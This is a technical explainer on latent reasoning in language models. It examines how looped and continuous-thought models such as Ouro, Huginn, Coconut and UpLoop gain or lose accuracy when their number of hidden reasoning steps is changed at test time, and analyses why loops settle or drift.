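# Performance collapse when the number of latent reasoning steps is changed at test time

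## Latent steps, step budgets and what it means for them to be load-bearing

Latent reasoning is a family of techniques in which a language model does extra computation on its internal vectors before it answers, without writing it out as text. It is an alternative to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes intermediate steps in words. One unit of the hidden computation is a latent step, and the number of latent steps a model runs before it must answer is its step budget. In most designs the budget is a setting separate from the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so an experimenter can take a model that ran six steps throughout training and run it with none, three or sixty.

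Changing the number of latent steps at test time barely affects some models but causes others to lose most of their accuracy. Such a collapse is a problem for anyone hoping to get better answers by adding computation. Researchers have also taken it as evidence that the latent steps were doing the reasoning, since removing idle steps should not reduce accuracy. That inference is weaker than it seems, partly because several experiments that look alike measure different things.

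### Two ways to add hidden steps

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer after another. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network, which works on each vector separately. A layer's output vectors are called hidden states. An output head multiplies the final hidden state h from the last layer by a matrix W and applies a softmax, so softmax(Wh) gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model outputs one token, appends it to the input and runs again.

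The number of layers limits how many sequential operations a model can perform before the first word of its answer, regardless of the question's difficulty. Writing out a chain of thought gets around this limit because each written token feeds a result back into the first layer. Latent reasoning aims for the same extra depth without writing the steps as text. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) sorts most methods into "vertical" ones, which repeat computation inside the hidden states, and "horizontal" ones, which add positions to the sequence.

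The vertical methods that matter here are looped models. They pass the hidden state through the same block of layers again and again:

h(t+1) = B(h(t), e)

Here B is the shared block, e is the embedded input and t counts the loops. After T loops the model turns h(T) into an answer. Because e appears on the right-hand side, the block receives the question again on each loop, which is called input re-injection. Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025), works this way. Its first two layers compute e, four shared layers form the block, and the last two layers produce the output. The state h(0) starts as random noise. With 32 loops, the model's eight distinct layers give it an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

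Some looped models leave e out of the update. Ouro, the model in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses the embedded question as its starting state and then applies h(t+1) = B(h(t)), so h must retain whatever the model still needs of the question. Designs also differ in which layers they repeat. Ouro repeats its entire stack, while *UpLoop* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converts an ordinary pretrained model by running each of its middle layers several times before moving on to the next.

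A continuous-thought model leaves the stack alone and lengthens the sequence. Normally the model picks a token and the embedding of that token becomes the next input. In latent mode the last hidden state itself becomes the next input:

c(j+1) = F(x, c(1), …, c(j))

where x is the embedded question, F is the whole transformer read at its final position, and each c is a continuous thought. An end-of-thought token then switches the model back to producing text. The standard example is Coconut, from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A loop overwrites its state, whereas a continuous thought joins a growing list, and attention can still reach the earlier thoughts and the question itself. A continuous-thought model therefore always has a path from question to answer that bypasses the thoughts.

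### Setting the budget

In a looped model, the experimenter changes only T if no part of the model depends on the loop number. UpLoop does not meet this condition, because loops two and three have separately learned gates that scale how strongly each loop can alter the state. A fourth loop has no gates of its own, so Chen and colleagues reused the third loop's gates. Geiping and colleagues tried a block that received the current step number as an input and found that the resulting models could not extrapolate.

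An experimenter can change the number of latent steps in a continuous-thought model by manually placing the end-of-thought token earlier or later than in training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, inserted the token early and forced the model to give its final answer immediately. Hao and colleagues ran one set of weights with zero to six thoughts, and the model then wrote the remaining reasoning steps in words. With zero latent steps, the model therefore answers without any intermediate steps in the first experiment but writes out a full chain of thought in the second.

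The meaning of a budget also depends on which budgets the model met in training. Ouro trained at a fixed depth: eight loops at first, then four after the longer setting made training unstable. Zhu and colleagues did compute a prediction loss after every loop, though, so stopping Ouro at two loops is not foreign to it in the way that running six would be. Huginn trained at randomly sampled depths. For each small batch, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops r in two stages:

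τ ~ Normal(log r̄ − σ²/2, σ), then r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1

with r̄ = 32 and σ = 1/2. Most draws fall below 32 and a few land far above it, so Huginn's training range fades out where Ouro's stops at an edge. Coconut is harder to classify. Its curriculum replaced written steps with thoughts a few at a time, which means the model did practise with small numbers of thoughts, but mostly with written reasoning to follow. Two thoughts and then an immediate answer is a combination that training rarely contained.

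### Three experiments that are easy to confuse

The cleanest experiment is to freeze one model and test it on the same questions, changing only the step budget. Any difference in accuracy then comes from changing the number of steps, but if the budget is outside the training range, part of the difference may arise because the model wasn't trained with that many steps.

Training a separate model for each budget instead measures how useful a given number of steps can become once the weights have adapted to it. Hao and colleagues trained Coconut with zero, one and two thoughts per reasoning step and found that accuracy on arithmetic problems rose with each increase. In such comparisons, the weights differ as well as the number of steps, and sometimes the training data does too. Dilgren and Wiegreffe observed that latent reasoning models are trained on worked solutions that are missing from the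 usual direct-answer baseline's training data. When they trained single models that could answer either directly or after latent steps, the advantage of the latent steps on two logic benchmarks almost disappeared.

Chen and colleagues ran both experiments on the same design, and the results below (accuracy in per cent) do not agree.

| Benchmark | Trained at 3 loops, run at 3 | Trained at 3 loops, run at 4 | Trained at 4 loops, run at 4 |
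|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 36.61 | 34.66 | 39.53 |
| AIME 2026 | 36.09 | 33.99 | 39.27 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 60.32 | 64.81 | 64.29 |
| Aider (code editing) | 43.61 | 43.86 | 37.59 |
| Average of 20 benchmarks | 58.07 | 58.55 | 58.70 |

On AIME 2025, adding a fourth loop to the frozen model lowers its score by about two points, while a model trained with four loops scores almost three points higher than the original. Whether a fourth loop appears to harm or help competition mathematics therefore depends on whether one reads the second column or the third. Each AIME exam set has just 30 problems, so the exact sizes of these changes are not very reliable, but the changes went in the same directions in both years. On Aider the two columns disagree in the opposite direction, and the averages hide these disagreements.

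The remaining experiment tests length extrapolation by using longer tasks than any in training, with longer numbers to add or more links to follow. The step budget can either stay fixed or grow with the input. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tests both options on binary addition, with the loop count either fixed at 20 or matched to the input length. With a fixed count, a model may fail only because it ran out of loops, whereas a growing count changes the budget and the task together, so either could cause the failure. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) also changes both, running a frozen block for more loops than in training on harder graphs. It finds that extra loops help only within a finite window, but this result reflects the combined effect of loops and difficulty, so it cannot be compared directly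 with a budget sweep over unchanged questions.

### Reading a curve of accuracy against steps

In a budget sweep, accuracy may rise, stay flat, peak and then decline, or drop sharply as the number of latent steps increases. These patterns are hard to interpret without comparing them to the accuracy with zero latent steps and the accuracy of guessing.

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a safety classifier, CoLaGuard, whose macro-F1 (a score that balances missed cases against false alarms) rises steadily from 80.92 with no latent steps to 83.78 with six. The classifier achieves nearly all of its final score without any latent steps, though a plot with an axis starting at 80 would make the gain look large.

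If accuracy stays flat as the number of steps changes, it can mean that the useful work finishes early and later steps leave it undisturbed, or that the steps never did anything. Ouali and colleagues trained a looped model with between 2 and 16 loops and found that its accuracy was level from 6 loops to 64, which is consistent with the first explanation. Measuring accuracy at zero steps can distinguish the two. In *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026), going from 20 latent steps to 40 changes the main method's accuracy by about one point, but with zero steps accuracy is 0.00. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that most continuous-thought methods were also flat on ProsQA, a synthetic logic benchmark, and stayed flat down to zero steps.

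An accuracy curve that rises and then falls as latent steps are added indicates overthinking, the loss of correct answers because further steps ran. PCCoT refines several hidden vectors in parallel. In tests by Ouali and colleagues, a PCCoT model trained with three rounds of refinement scored 54.1% with three rounds and 42.8% with twelve. If the extra rounds also corrected some wrong answers, this drop understates how many correct answers were lost, because it is a net change.

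The guessing level matters most when interpreting sharp drops. In the experiments of Cui and colleagues, CoLaR was the method most sensitive to its step budget. With zero steps, its accuracy fell to nearly 0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and to about 50% on ProsQA. Both scores are at the guessing level, because ProsQA questions have two possible answers. CODI, another continuous-thought method, kept about 30% accuracy on GSM8K at zero steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured roughly the same accuracy (30.1%) for a model of the same size trained only to answer directly, so the latent steps can account only for CODI's accuracy above that level.

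For looped models, a test with zero loops can be uninformative. Huginn with zero loops would pass pure noise to its closing layers, so its accuracy would have to be at chance whatever the loops normally do. Ouro's natural minimum is a single loop, which makes it an ordinary transformer.

### What load-bearing means

Latent steps are load-bearing when the model needs the content of their hidden states to reach its answer. This is a stronger claim than saying the model needs more computation, because extra positions or passes could help just by adding computation, regardless of what the hidden states contain.

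Suppose a frozen model scores A(k) with its own k latent states and A(0) with none. Let R(k) be its score when it keeps all k states but the experimenter has overwritten them with something that contains no information about the question. Then

A(k) − A(0) = [A(k) − R(k)] + [R(k) − A(0)]

The first bracket is the contribution of content, and the second is the contribution of having k extra states of any kind. A budget sweep measures only the left-hand side. The stated aim of the CoLaGuard sweep was to test whether the latent steps are "functionally load-bearing", but it did not measure R(k), so it doesn't show how much of its 2.86-point gain comes from content and how much from the extra states.

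The division also depends on what replaces the states. Ouali and colleagues tried several replacements on their own model, which refines random noise into a block of eight hidden vectors before answering. The model scored 55.3% on GSM8K with its own vectors and 40.6% with none, a gap of 14.7 points. With the average of the vectors from many questions it scored 47.4%, which attributes 7.9 points of the gap to content and 6.8 to the presence of something in the expected place. With the vectors from a different question it scored 5.9%, which would attribute 49.4 points to content, more than three times the entire gap. The swapped vectors were actively misleading, so this result shows that the model uses the content when it is there, but not how much the model needs it. The 40.6% score without any vectors suggests that the model doesn't need the content on many questions.

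Hao and colleagues tested the same distinction by training variants of Coconut, one with identical pause tokens in place of the thoughts and another with nothing in their place. On GSM8K the scores were 34.1% with thoughts, 24.1% with pauses and 21.6% with neither, so most of the gain was associated with content. On ProsQA they were 97.0%, 96.6% and 95.5%, so content made almost no difference. Because the models were trained separately, these results indicate how much a model can be trained to benefit from continuous thoughts on each task, but they are weaker evidence about what the thoughts in one particular model carry.

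This kind of test is hard to apply to looped models. Overwriting Huginn's state with fresh noise after ten of 32 loops is the same as starting over with 22, because the block receives the question again on the next loop. The content test then becomes a budget test again. Overwriting Ouro's state at every position erases the question along with any reasoning, so performance is certain to collapse. Evidence about content in looped models therefore has to come from finer interventions or from reading the states directly.

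*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that stopping early and decoding an answer shows when the correct answer first becomes readable, which may be well before or after the steps the model needs. The same study found that altering a single continuous thought can change the final answer, with a much larger effect at some positions than at others. A model with a budget of six steps may therefore have only two that are load-bearing.

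## Language models run for fewer or more loops than in training

Zhu and colleagues ran four frozen Ouro models with every number of loops from one to eight. The models had finished training with four. Two are base models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The other two are "Thinking" versions, which the team fine-tuned on about 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code, to write out a long solution before answering. A Thinking model runs the chosen number of loops for every token of its written solution, so it reasons both in words and in loops.

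The base models were tested on multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a short passage). The Thinking models were tested on harder problems, including OlympiadBench (olympiad-level science and mathematics questions) and AIME 2025. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each number of loops.

| Loops | 1.4B base, MMLU | 1.4B base, HellaSwag | 2.6B base, MMLU | 2.6B base, HellaSwag | 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 1.4B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 |
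|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21 | 55.24 | 51.55 | 68.94 | 2.22 | 0.33 | 18.96 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 60.43 | 71.15 | 67.63 | 77.61 | 59.70 | 25.00 | 68.59 | 40.67 |
| 3 | 66.71 | 74.07 | 73.57 | 79.12 | 70.67 | 43.33 | 75.56 | 50.67 |
| 4 | 67.45 | 74.29 | 74.60 | 79.56 | 71.55 | 46.30 | 76.44 | 50.30 |
| 5 | 66.64 | 73.72 | 74.43 | 79.57 | 72.30 | 47.00 | 71.85 | 49.33 |
| 6 | 65.77 | 72.77 | 73.79 | 79.63 | 69.48 | 43.00 | 69.19 | 46.00 |
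| 7 | 65.28 | 72.35 | 72.92 | 79.59 | 69.04 | 41.00 | 57.63 | 38.00 |
| 8 | 64.49 | 71.60 | 72.24 | 79.50 | 66.81 | 38.00 | 39.26 | 24.33 |

The accuracy curves all have much the same shape up to four loops, with most of the gain coming from the second loop, but they diverge after that. Each base model was tested on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and none of the twelve scores fell by more than three points between four loops and eight. Over the same range, the 2.6B Thinking model lost about half its accuracy on both OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. The 1.4B Thinking model lost only five points on one and eight on the other, and did slightly better at five loops than at four. A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the small differences between three, four and five loops mean little, but the 2.6B model's loss is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

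Four loops is also a less exact limit on training than the table suggests, because Ouro ran at eight loops for the first 3 trillion of its 7.7 trillion training tokens. The 1.4B model kept the 24 layers from that stage. To make the 2.6B model, Zhu and colleagues duplicated those layers into a stack of 48 when they cut the loop count to four, so the 48-layer stack never trained at eight loops. At eight loops, the 2.6B model makes 384 layer passes, twice as many as it ever made in training, whereas the 1.4B model makes 192, as it did in the first stage. This may be why the larger model's performance falls so much more. But the two models also differ in size, and the sweep can't separate the two explanations.

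One measure, the safety of the models' replies, kept improving as loops were added beyond four, up to eight. Zhu and colleagues gave the models 330 requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of prohibited requests, and had GPT-4o grade how harmful each reply was. In the 1.4B model, the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts also moved further apart as loops were added, which suggests that the model really did get better at telling them apart. But muddled replies are also less harmful, so the grades alone don't show that the model's judgement holds up better than its mathematics when it runs for more loops than in training.

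### Cutting the budget below the training depth

The 1.4B Thinking model scores 2.03% with one loop and 47.37% with four on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test covering about 285 graduate disciplines. SuperGPQA questions typically have around ten options, so blind guessing would score roughly 10%. The much lower one-loop score suggests that the model usually fails to produce a usable answer, so it is a poor measure of what the model can work out at that depth.

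The base models are more informative, since even at one loop they stay well above the 25% guessing level on MMLU. Zhu and colleagues compared the gains from one loop to four across subjects and concluded that loops help mainly with reasoning and much less with recalling facts. Elementary mathematics rose from 31% to 79%, while "global facts" rose only from 36% to 39%. Other subjects fit this conclusion poorly, since high-school government and politics gained 40 points and high-school mathematics only 18. The smallest relative gain was in "moral scenarios", but the model was close to guessing at both depths, so the result can't show whether that subject needs loops. Loops do seem to help with reasoning, but a good part of the gain seems to come from letting the network finish a computation it needs for nearly every kind of question.

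A comparison by Geiping and colleagues separates the benefit of depth from the harm of running a model at an unfamiliar depth. They trained Huginn with a random number of loops, averaging about 32, and trained a second model with the same layers and data to make a single pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored 53.6% on ARC-Easy (school science questions) with 32 loops and 34.0% with one, while the single-pass model scored 46.4%. Training for one pass could therefore recover about 12 of the roughly 20 points that Huginn lost when cut to one loop, and only about 7 required the extra depth.

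On GSM8K, by contrast, Huginn scored 10.2% with 32 loops and 0.15% with one, while the twin scored only 2.2%, so most of the gap reflects depth. Longer training made Huginn more dependent on its loops. Between 180 and 800 billion training tokens, its ARC-Easy score rose by 16 points with 32 loops but by less than one point with one.

The scores of the final Huginn model at five depths, all at or below the training mean, are as follows (accuracy in per cent).

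| Benchmark | Guessing | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 34.89 | 57.19 | 66.07 | 68.43 | 69.91 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 24.06 | 22.95 | 32.50 | 34.38 | 38.23 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 29.34 | 36.07 | 45.08 | 48.65 | 65.21 |
| MMLU | 25 | 23.60 | 23.32 | 24.88 | 29.21 | 31.38 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 26.80 | 18.60 | 22.00 | 24.00 | 38.80 |
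| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 55.33 | 65.12 | 70.72 | 73.99 | 76.22 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25 | 47.10 | 84.80 | 91.50 | 93.60 | 93.50 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 50 | 49.41 | 55.24 | 55.64 | 57.77 | 59.43 |

Accuracy on SciQ almost reaches its final value after eight loops, and accuracy on ARC-Easy rises only 1.5 points over the last sixteen loops. Accuracy on MMLU stays at chance until between eight and sixteen loops, and never rises far above it.

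The late jumps on HellaSwag and OpenBookQA look suspicious. Geiping and colleagues describe HellaSwag accuracy as close to its peak at eight loops, yet in these figures it rises 17 points between 16 and 32. A likely explanation is that the columns for 4, 8 and 16 loops contain raw accuracy, while the columns for 1 and 32 contain accuracy adjusted for the length of each answer option. That would also explain why OpenBookQA accuracy starts above guessing but falls below it at four loops. Those two rows, and perhaps ARC-Challenge, are therefore poor evidence about the effect of depth.

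The number of loops that help on a question also depends on what else is in the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples. With one example it kept improving until about 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples until about 32. A single "useful depth" for a benchmark therefore depends partly on the test set-up.

Geiping and colleagues do report one GSM8K score with more loops than the training mean, 47.2% at 64 loops, compared with 42.1% at 32. The 64-loop score comes from different weights, averaged over 75 checkpoints, so it doesn't show that the additional 32 loops helped.

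In an earlier, failed training run of the same design, the model learned not to use the state from the previous loop. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) was therefore the same with one loop as with 32.

A model trained at random depths can still fail when run for only a few loops, depending on how those depths are drawn. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of drawing them for a 140-million-parameter looped model with a training mean of eight loops. Either all the sequences in a small batch shared one random depth, or each sequence had its own. At eight loops the two models were nearly identical, with losses of 2.97 and 2.98 respectively. At one loop, the model trained with shared depths had a loss of 8.99 (a perplexity of about 8,000), while the model trained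 with separate depths had a loss of 3.38 (a perplexity of about 29). One loop is a rare draw when the mean is eight, and separate draws presumably spread those rare cases over many more of the weight updates.

### Adding loops beyond the training depth

Prairie and colleagues also ran Parcae models of four sizes, from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for up to twice their mean training depth. At every size the gains levelled off near the mean. To describe the curve they trained further models with means between 2 and 12 loops, tested them with up to 24, and fitted

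L(T) = L∞ + Z·e^(−zT)

where L(T) is the loss per token after T loops, L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches, Z sets how much loss the loops can remove, and z is the rate at which they remove it. The decay rate turned out to be inversely proportional to the mean training depth μ, which gave a combined law:

L(T) = [E + X·N(μ)^(−x) + Y·D^(−y)] + Z·e^(−zT/μ)

The bracketed term is the loss floor, which depends only on training. D is the number of training tokens, N(μ) is the parameter count the model would have if every loop had its own weights, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The law predicted the loss of models left out of the fit to within about 1.3%.

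The last term depends on T and μ only through the ratio T/μ. If, for example, 5% of the removable loss were left at T = μ, doubling the loops would leave 0.25%, and running the model any longer would gain almost nothing. A model with a higher training mean has a lower floor but needs proportionally more loops to get near it, which Prairie and colleagues list as a limitation of looping.

An exponential decay can only go down, so this law cannot represent overthinking. It suits models in which extra loops change very little. It clearly doesn't suit the 2.6B Thinking version of Ouro, at least if one extends it from loss to accuracy, which the law doesn't cover.

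The levelling off may come from parts of the model that have no trained parameters for the new loops. Yao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ARLoop*, tested a design where this can be checked directly. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. In ARLoop, each layer instead receives a weighted mixture of the outputs from earlier depths, and a learned query vector for that depth sets the weights. A model trained on at most four loops has no query vectors for loops five to eight.

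Yao and colleagues added the missing vectors and trained them on another 500 million tokens, keeping everything else frozen. Perplexity still didn't improve past four loops in either the 140-million- or the 370-million-parameter model, so the missing vectors were not the main obstacle. The shared layers had never learned to do anything useful with a fifth loop, and better access to earlier results didn't change that.

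The ARLoop models in this test had trained on random depths, drawn for each sequence from a Poisson distribution with mean four and capped at four. Parcae's training depths had no such cap, but its gains still ended near the mean. Training on random depths also made predictions at four loops slightly worse. The 140-million-parameter model trained this way had a perplexity of 16.69 at four loops, against 16.07 for a model that always trained at four. Yao and colleagues found a similar gap at the larger size. Random depths did allow the model to run with fewer loops, but it gained nothing from additional ones.

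Retrofitted models are ordinary pretrained transformers that are later trained to loop. In UpLoop, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on about 13 billion tokens, raising the loop count in stages from one to three. Running a fourth loop without further training raised the model's average score slightly, from 58.07% to 58.55%. All six coding benchmarks improved, with HumanEval+ (writing short functions) rising from 68.3% to 72.0%, but scores fell on all five mathematics benchmarks. The drop on GSM-Plus, a variant of GSM8K, was only a tenth of a point.

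The training method may explain why nothing collapsed. With UpLoop's gates, the second and third loops write only 14% to 21% as much into the hidden state as the first pass, so a fourth loop only slightly changes a nearly finished state. Training also penalised any loop that did not lower the previous loop's loss by a set margin, which pushed the later loops towards helpful corrections. However, Chen and colleagues tested just one loop beyond the training range. Ouro's 2.6B Thinking model also lost only about five points on OlympiadBench at its first extra loop, and its score fell most steeply at the seventh and eighth loops.

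Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, trained separate 7-billion-parameter coding models from scratch with one, two and three loops, and tested each at the loop count used in its training. The models scored 43.0%, 64.4% and 27.6%, respectively, on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real faults in software projects. The three-loop model did worse than the one-loop model, but this drop was not caused by changing the number of loops at test time.

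Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to how the model runs its loops in parallel. It gives each token the previous loop's state for the token before it, so every additional loop introduces a mismatch between the token and the state. They measured how different neighbouring states were and found that the mismatch stayed roughly constant from loop to loop, while the benefit of each loop shrank quickly after the second. By their account, the mismatch outweighs the benefit at the third loop. Sequential models don't have this mismatch, and in UpLoop a model trained with four loops had a slightly higher average than one trained with three. The LoopCoder-v2 results still show that performance can decline with more loops even when a model is tested with the number it was trained on.

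### Why multiple-choice scores hold while long solutions fail

The contrast between Ouro's base and Thinking models remains the most puzzling result. Four extra loops lowered the 2.6B base model's score on HellaSwag by 0.06 points and the 2.6B Thinking model's score on OlympiadBench by 37 points.

Part of the answer lies in how the tests work. On HellaSwag or MMLU the base model writes nothing. The evaluation software looks up the log-probability that the model assigns to each candidate answer and picks the highest. If s(c) is the score of the correct answer and s(w) the score of the best wrong one, the question counts as correct whenever

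s(c) − s(w) > 0

Extra loops could shrink that gap on most questions without reversing it on many. The model would then become less certain, but its accuracy would barely change. An olympiad solution is far more vulnerable to errors, because each token becomes input for everything after it, so one bad token can derail the rest of the solution.

Ouro's individual decisions seem to settle as the number of loops increases. Zhu and colleagues asked the 1.4B model whether pairs of questions from the website Quora had the same meaning. Its verdicts at two and three loops agreed on only 551 of 1,000 pairs, but from four loops onwards, each additional loop changed almost none of the verdicts. This fits the flat multiple-choice curves, though whether it happens because the state approaches a fixed point depends on the dynamics of the loop.

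Small changes can still add up over a long text. Suppose that extra loops give every token an additional chance ε of a mistake that ruins the solution, and that these chances are independent. The share of previously correct solutions that survive n tokens is then

(1 − ε)^n ≈ e^(−εn)

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 5,000, about 61% survive. With the same ε, about 99% would survive over a 100-token answer, and the effect on a single choice would be too small to detect. The values of ε and n are invented for illustration.

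The formula can also be solved for ε using the OlympiadBench scores of the 2.6B Thinking model. With the same invented length of 5,000 tokens, the losses relative to four loops would require ε to be about 0.00001 at five loops, 0.00002 at six, 0.00006 at seven and 0.00013 at eight. Errors too rare to show up in any multiple-choice test could therefore account for the whole drop. This makes compounding a plausible explanation but is far from proving it.

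The comparison between model sizes is a problem for the simplest version of the compounding explanation. From four loops to eight, the 1.4B base model loses more on MMLU and HellaSwag than the 2.6B base model does. The order is reversed for the Thinking models on OlympiadBench, where the 1.4B model loses 7% of its score and the 2.6B model loses 49%. For compounding to explain both losses, εn would have to be about ten times as large in the 2.6B Thinking model, even though the 2.6B base model is more stable on single decisions. In principle, εn could be that much larger because the model's solutions are much longer, because fine-tuning made the model more fragile, or because its 48-layer stack was never trained at eight loops.

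An extra loop can also change a token without causing a mistake. Chen and colleagues gave UpLoop the same preceding text at each depth and found that the third loop changed its top choice for the next token at 3.45% of positions. Over 5,000 tokens, that would be around 170 changes. If even a few per cent of them had ruined the solution, hardly any long solutions would have been correct. Yet models trained with three loops did better on most benchmarks than models trained with two, so most changes must be harmless or helpful. The results after UpLoop's fourth loop support this, because code and mathematics both required generated text but their scores moved in opposite directions. Length can magnify the effect of an extra loop, but it doesn't determine whether that effect is good or bad.

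The independence assumption is doubtful too. Errors are likely to cluster, because every token passes through the same weights and later tokens attend to hidden states that the extra loops have already altered. The formula also treats every error as fatal, but a model that writes out its reasoning sometimes corrects its mistakes.

The Ouro sweep also changes both the answer format and the weights, because its multiple-choice scores come from base models and its long solutions from fine-tuned ones. SuperGPQA helps a little because the Thinking models write out their reasoning before choosing an option. From four loops to eight, the 1.4B Thinking model's SuperGPQA score fell from 47.37% to 42.88%, a relative drop of about 9%, while the 1.4B base model's MMLU score had a relative drop of about 4%. This is consistent with extra loops mainly harming written reasoning, although the questions and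 the weights both differ. A cleaner test would run one Thinking model at four and eight loops, both on multiple-choice questions scored by log-probability and on problems whose written solutions range from a few dozen tokens to many thousands. If errors compound, the share of correct answers lost at eight loops should grow steadily with solution length. If the fine-tuned weights stop working at that depth, short solutions should suffer badly as well.

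## Why extra loops settle or drift

Whether extra loops harm a model depends largely on what happens to the hidden state when the same block keeps acting on it. A state made of a single number is enough to show the two main possibilities. Suppose each loop halves the state and adds 1:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 1

Starting from 0, the state is 1.875 after four loops and 1.992 after eight. It is approaching the fixed point 2, which another loop leaves unchanged (0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2). A readout fitted to the state after four loops would still work after eight, because its input has changed by only about 6%.

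If 1 replaces 0.5, the state equals the number of loops, so it is 4 after four loops and 8 after eight. A readout fitted at four loops then receives values that were absent from its training when the model runs for eight.

For the general rule x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b, the fixed point is b/(1 − a), and each loop multiplies the distance to it by a. The state settles if a lies between −1 and 1. At a = 1, disturbances never fade, so a disturbance of 0.1 is still 0.1 after a thousand loops.

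The number b represents the question. Because the loop adds b at every step, the resting state b/(1 − a) depends on it. If b were only the starting value, with x(0) = b and x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t), the state would shrink to 0 whatever the question was. The state of a loop that settles therefore tends to stop depending on the input unless the loop keeps receiving it.

### From one number to a hidden state

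In a real model the state is a long vector, and one loop has the form

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + R(x(t), e)

The matrix A carries the old state forward, B adds the embedded question e, and R is the nonlinear remainder, which contains the attention and feed-forward computations. The spectral radius of A, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues and corresponds to a. Without R, the state would settle from any starting point if ρ(A) were below 1.

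With R included, what matters near a fixed point x* is the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the whole update. A small disturbance δ evolves as

δ(t+1) ≈ J·δ(t), with J = A + ∂R/∂x

and it eventually dies out if ρ(J) < 1. Researchers report sometimes ρ(A) and sometimes ρ(J). A value of ρ(A) below 1 doesn't guarantee that ρ(J) is below 1 as well, because R can amplify what A shrinks.

### Which language models settle

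*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) ran four models for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems. The models were Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, a 770-million-parameter Parcae model and a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B that other researchers had retrofitted with a loop. The paper treated the state after 128 loops as an approximate fixed point and measured each earlier state's distance from it. Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama approached this point quickly and stayed near it, while Ouro kept drifting.

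Once the state settles, each layer in the block still changes it, but each layer's output is the same from one loop to the next, so the state ends every loop where it started.

Ouro's steps from one loop to the next keep shrinking, but its state could still drift endlessly, since steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero while their total grows without limit. This may help to explain why Ouro's verdicts on pairs of questions looked settled after four loops even though its long solutions got worse. Ouro also normalises its state after every loop, rescaling the vectors to a standard size, so the state can't grow without limit but can still wander.

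The states of a few tokens in Huginn never settle either. Geiping and colleagues had noticed that some orbit or drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found this behaviour in about 0.02% of GSM8K tokens when the prompt had no system message, and in 0.14% when it began with a long description of the assistant's character. The exact rates depend on thresholds they chose by eye, but non-settling tokens were rare at every threshold they tried.

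They also measured ρ(A) in trained models and found 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama and, for retrofitted versions of two other small models, 0.45 (TinyLlama) and 0.52 (OLMo-2). At 0.48, four applications of A shrink a disturbance along its slowest-fading direction to about 5% of its original size. Huginn's value was 0.24, but this is hard to interpret because Huginn normalises its state at every layer, so the equation above doesn't describe it.

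### Re-injection and normalisation

These models differ in size, data and training as well as in design, so comparing them can't show which features make a loop settle. Blayney and colleagues therefore looped untrained 12-layer models, using five seeds for each design. No design was stable without input re-injection. Most settled with it, but Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers remained unstable, so adding re-injection alone might not stop Ouro's drift.

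The state of one of the unstable designs grew without limit but appeared to settle when judged by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Each new update had become too small relative to the state to change its direction.

The effect of re-injection on an untrained model follows from how the model combines the old state with the question. In a standard residual design without re-injection, the old state passes through unchanged and the block adds something to it. A is then the identity matrix, with ρ(A) = 1, as in the counting example. With re-injection, a matrix with D rows and 2D columns merges the old state and the question, each a vector of D numbers. The half that acts on the old state is A. If its entries are random with standard deviation σ, then for large D

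ρ(A) ≈ σ√D

Xavier initialisation, a common rule for choosing random starting weights, sets σ² = 2/(3D) for a matrix of this shape, which gives ρ(A) ≈ 0.82. Training could raise ρ(A) again, but the measurements above show that it doesn't always do so.

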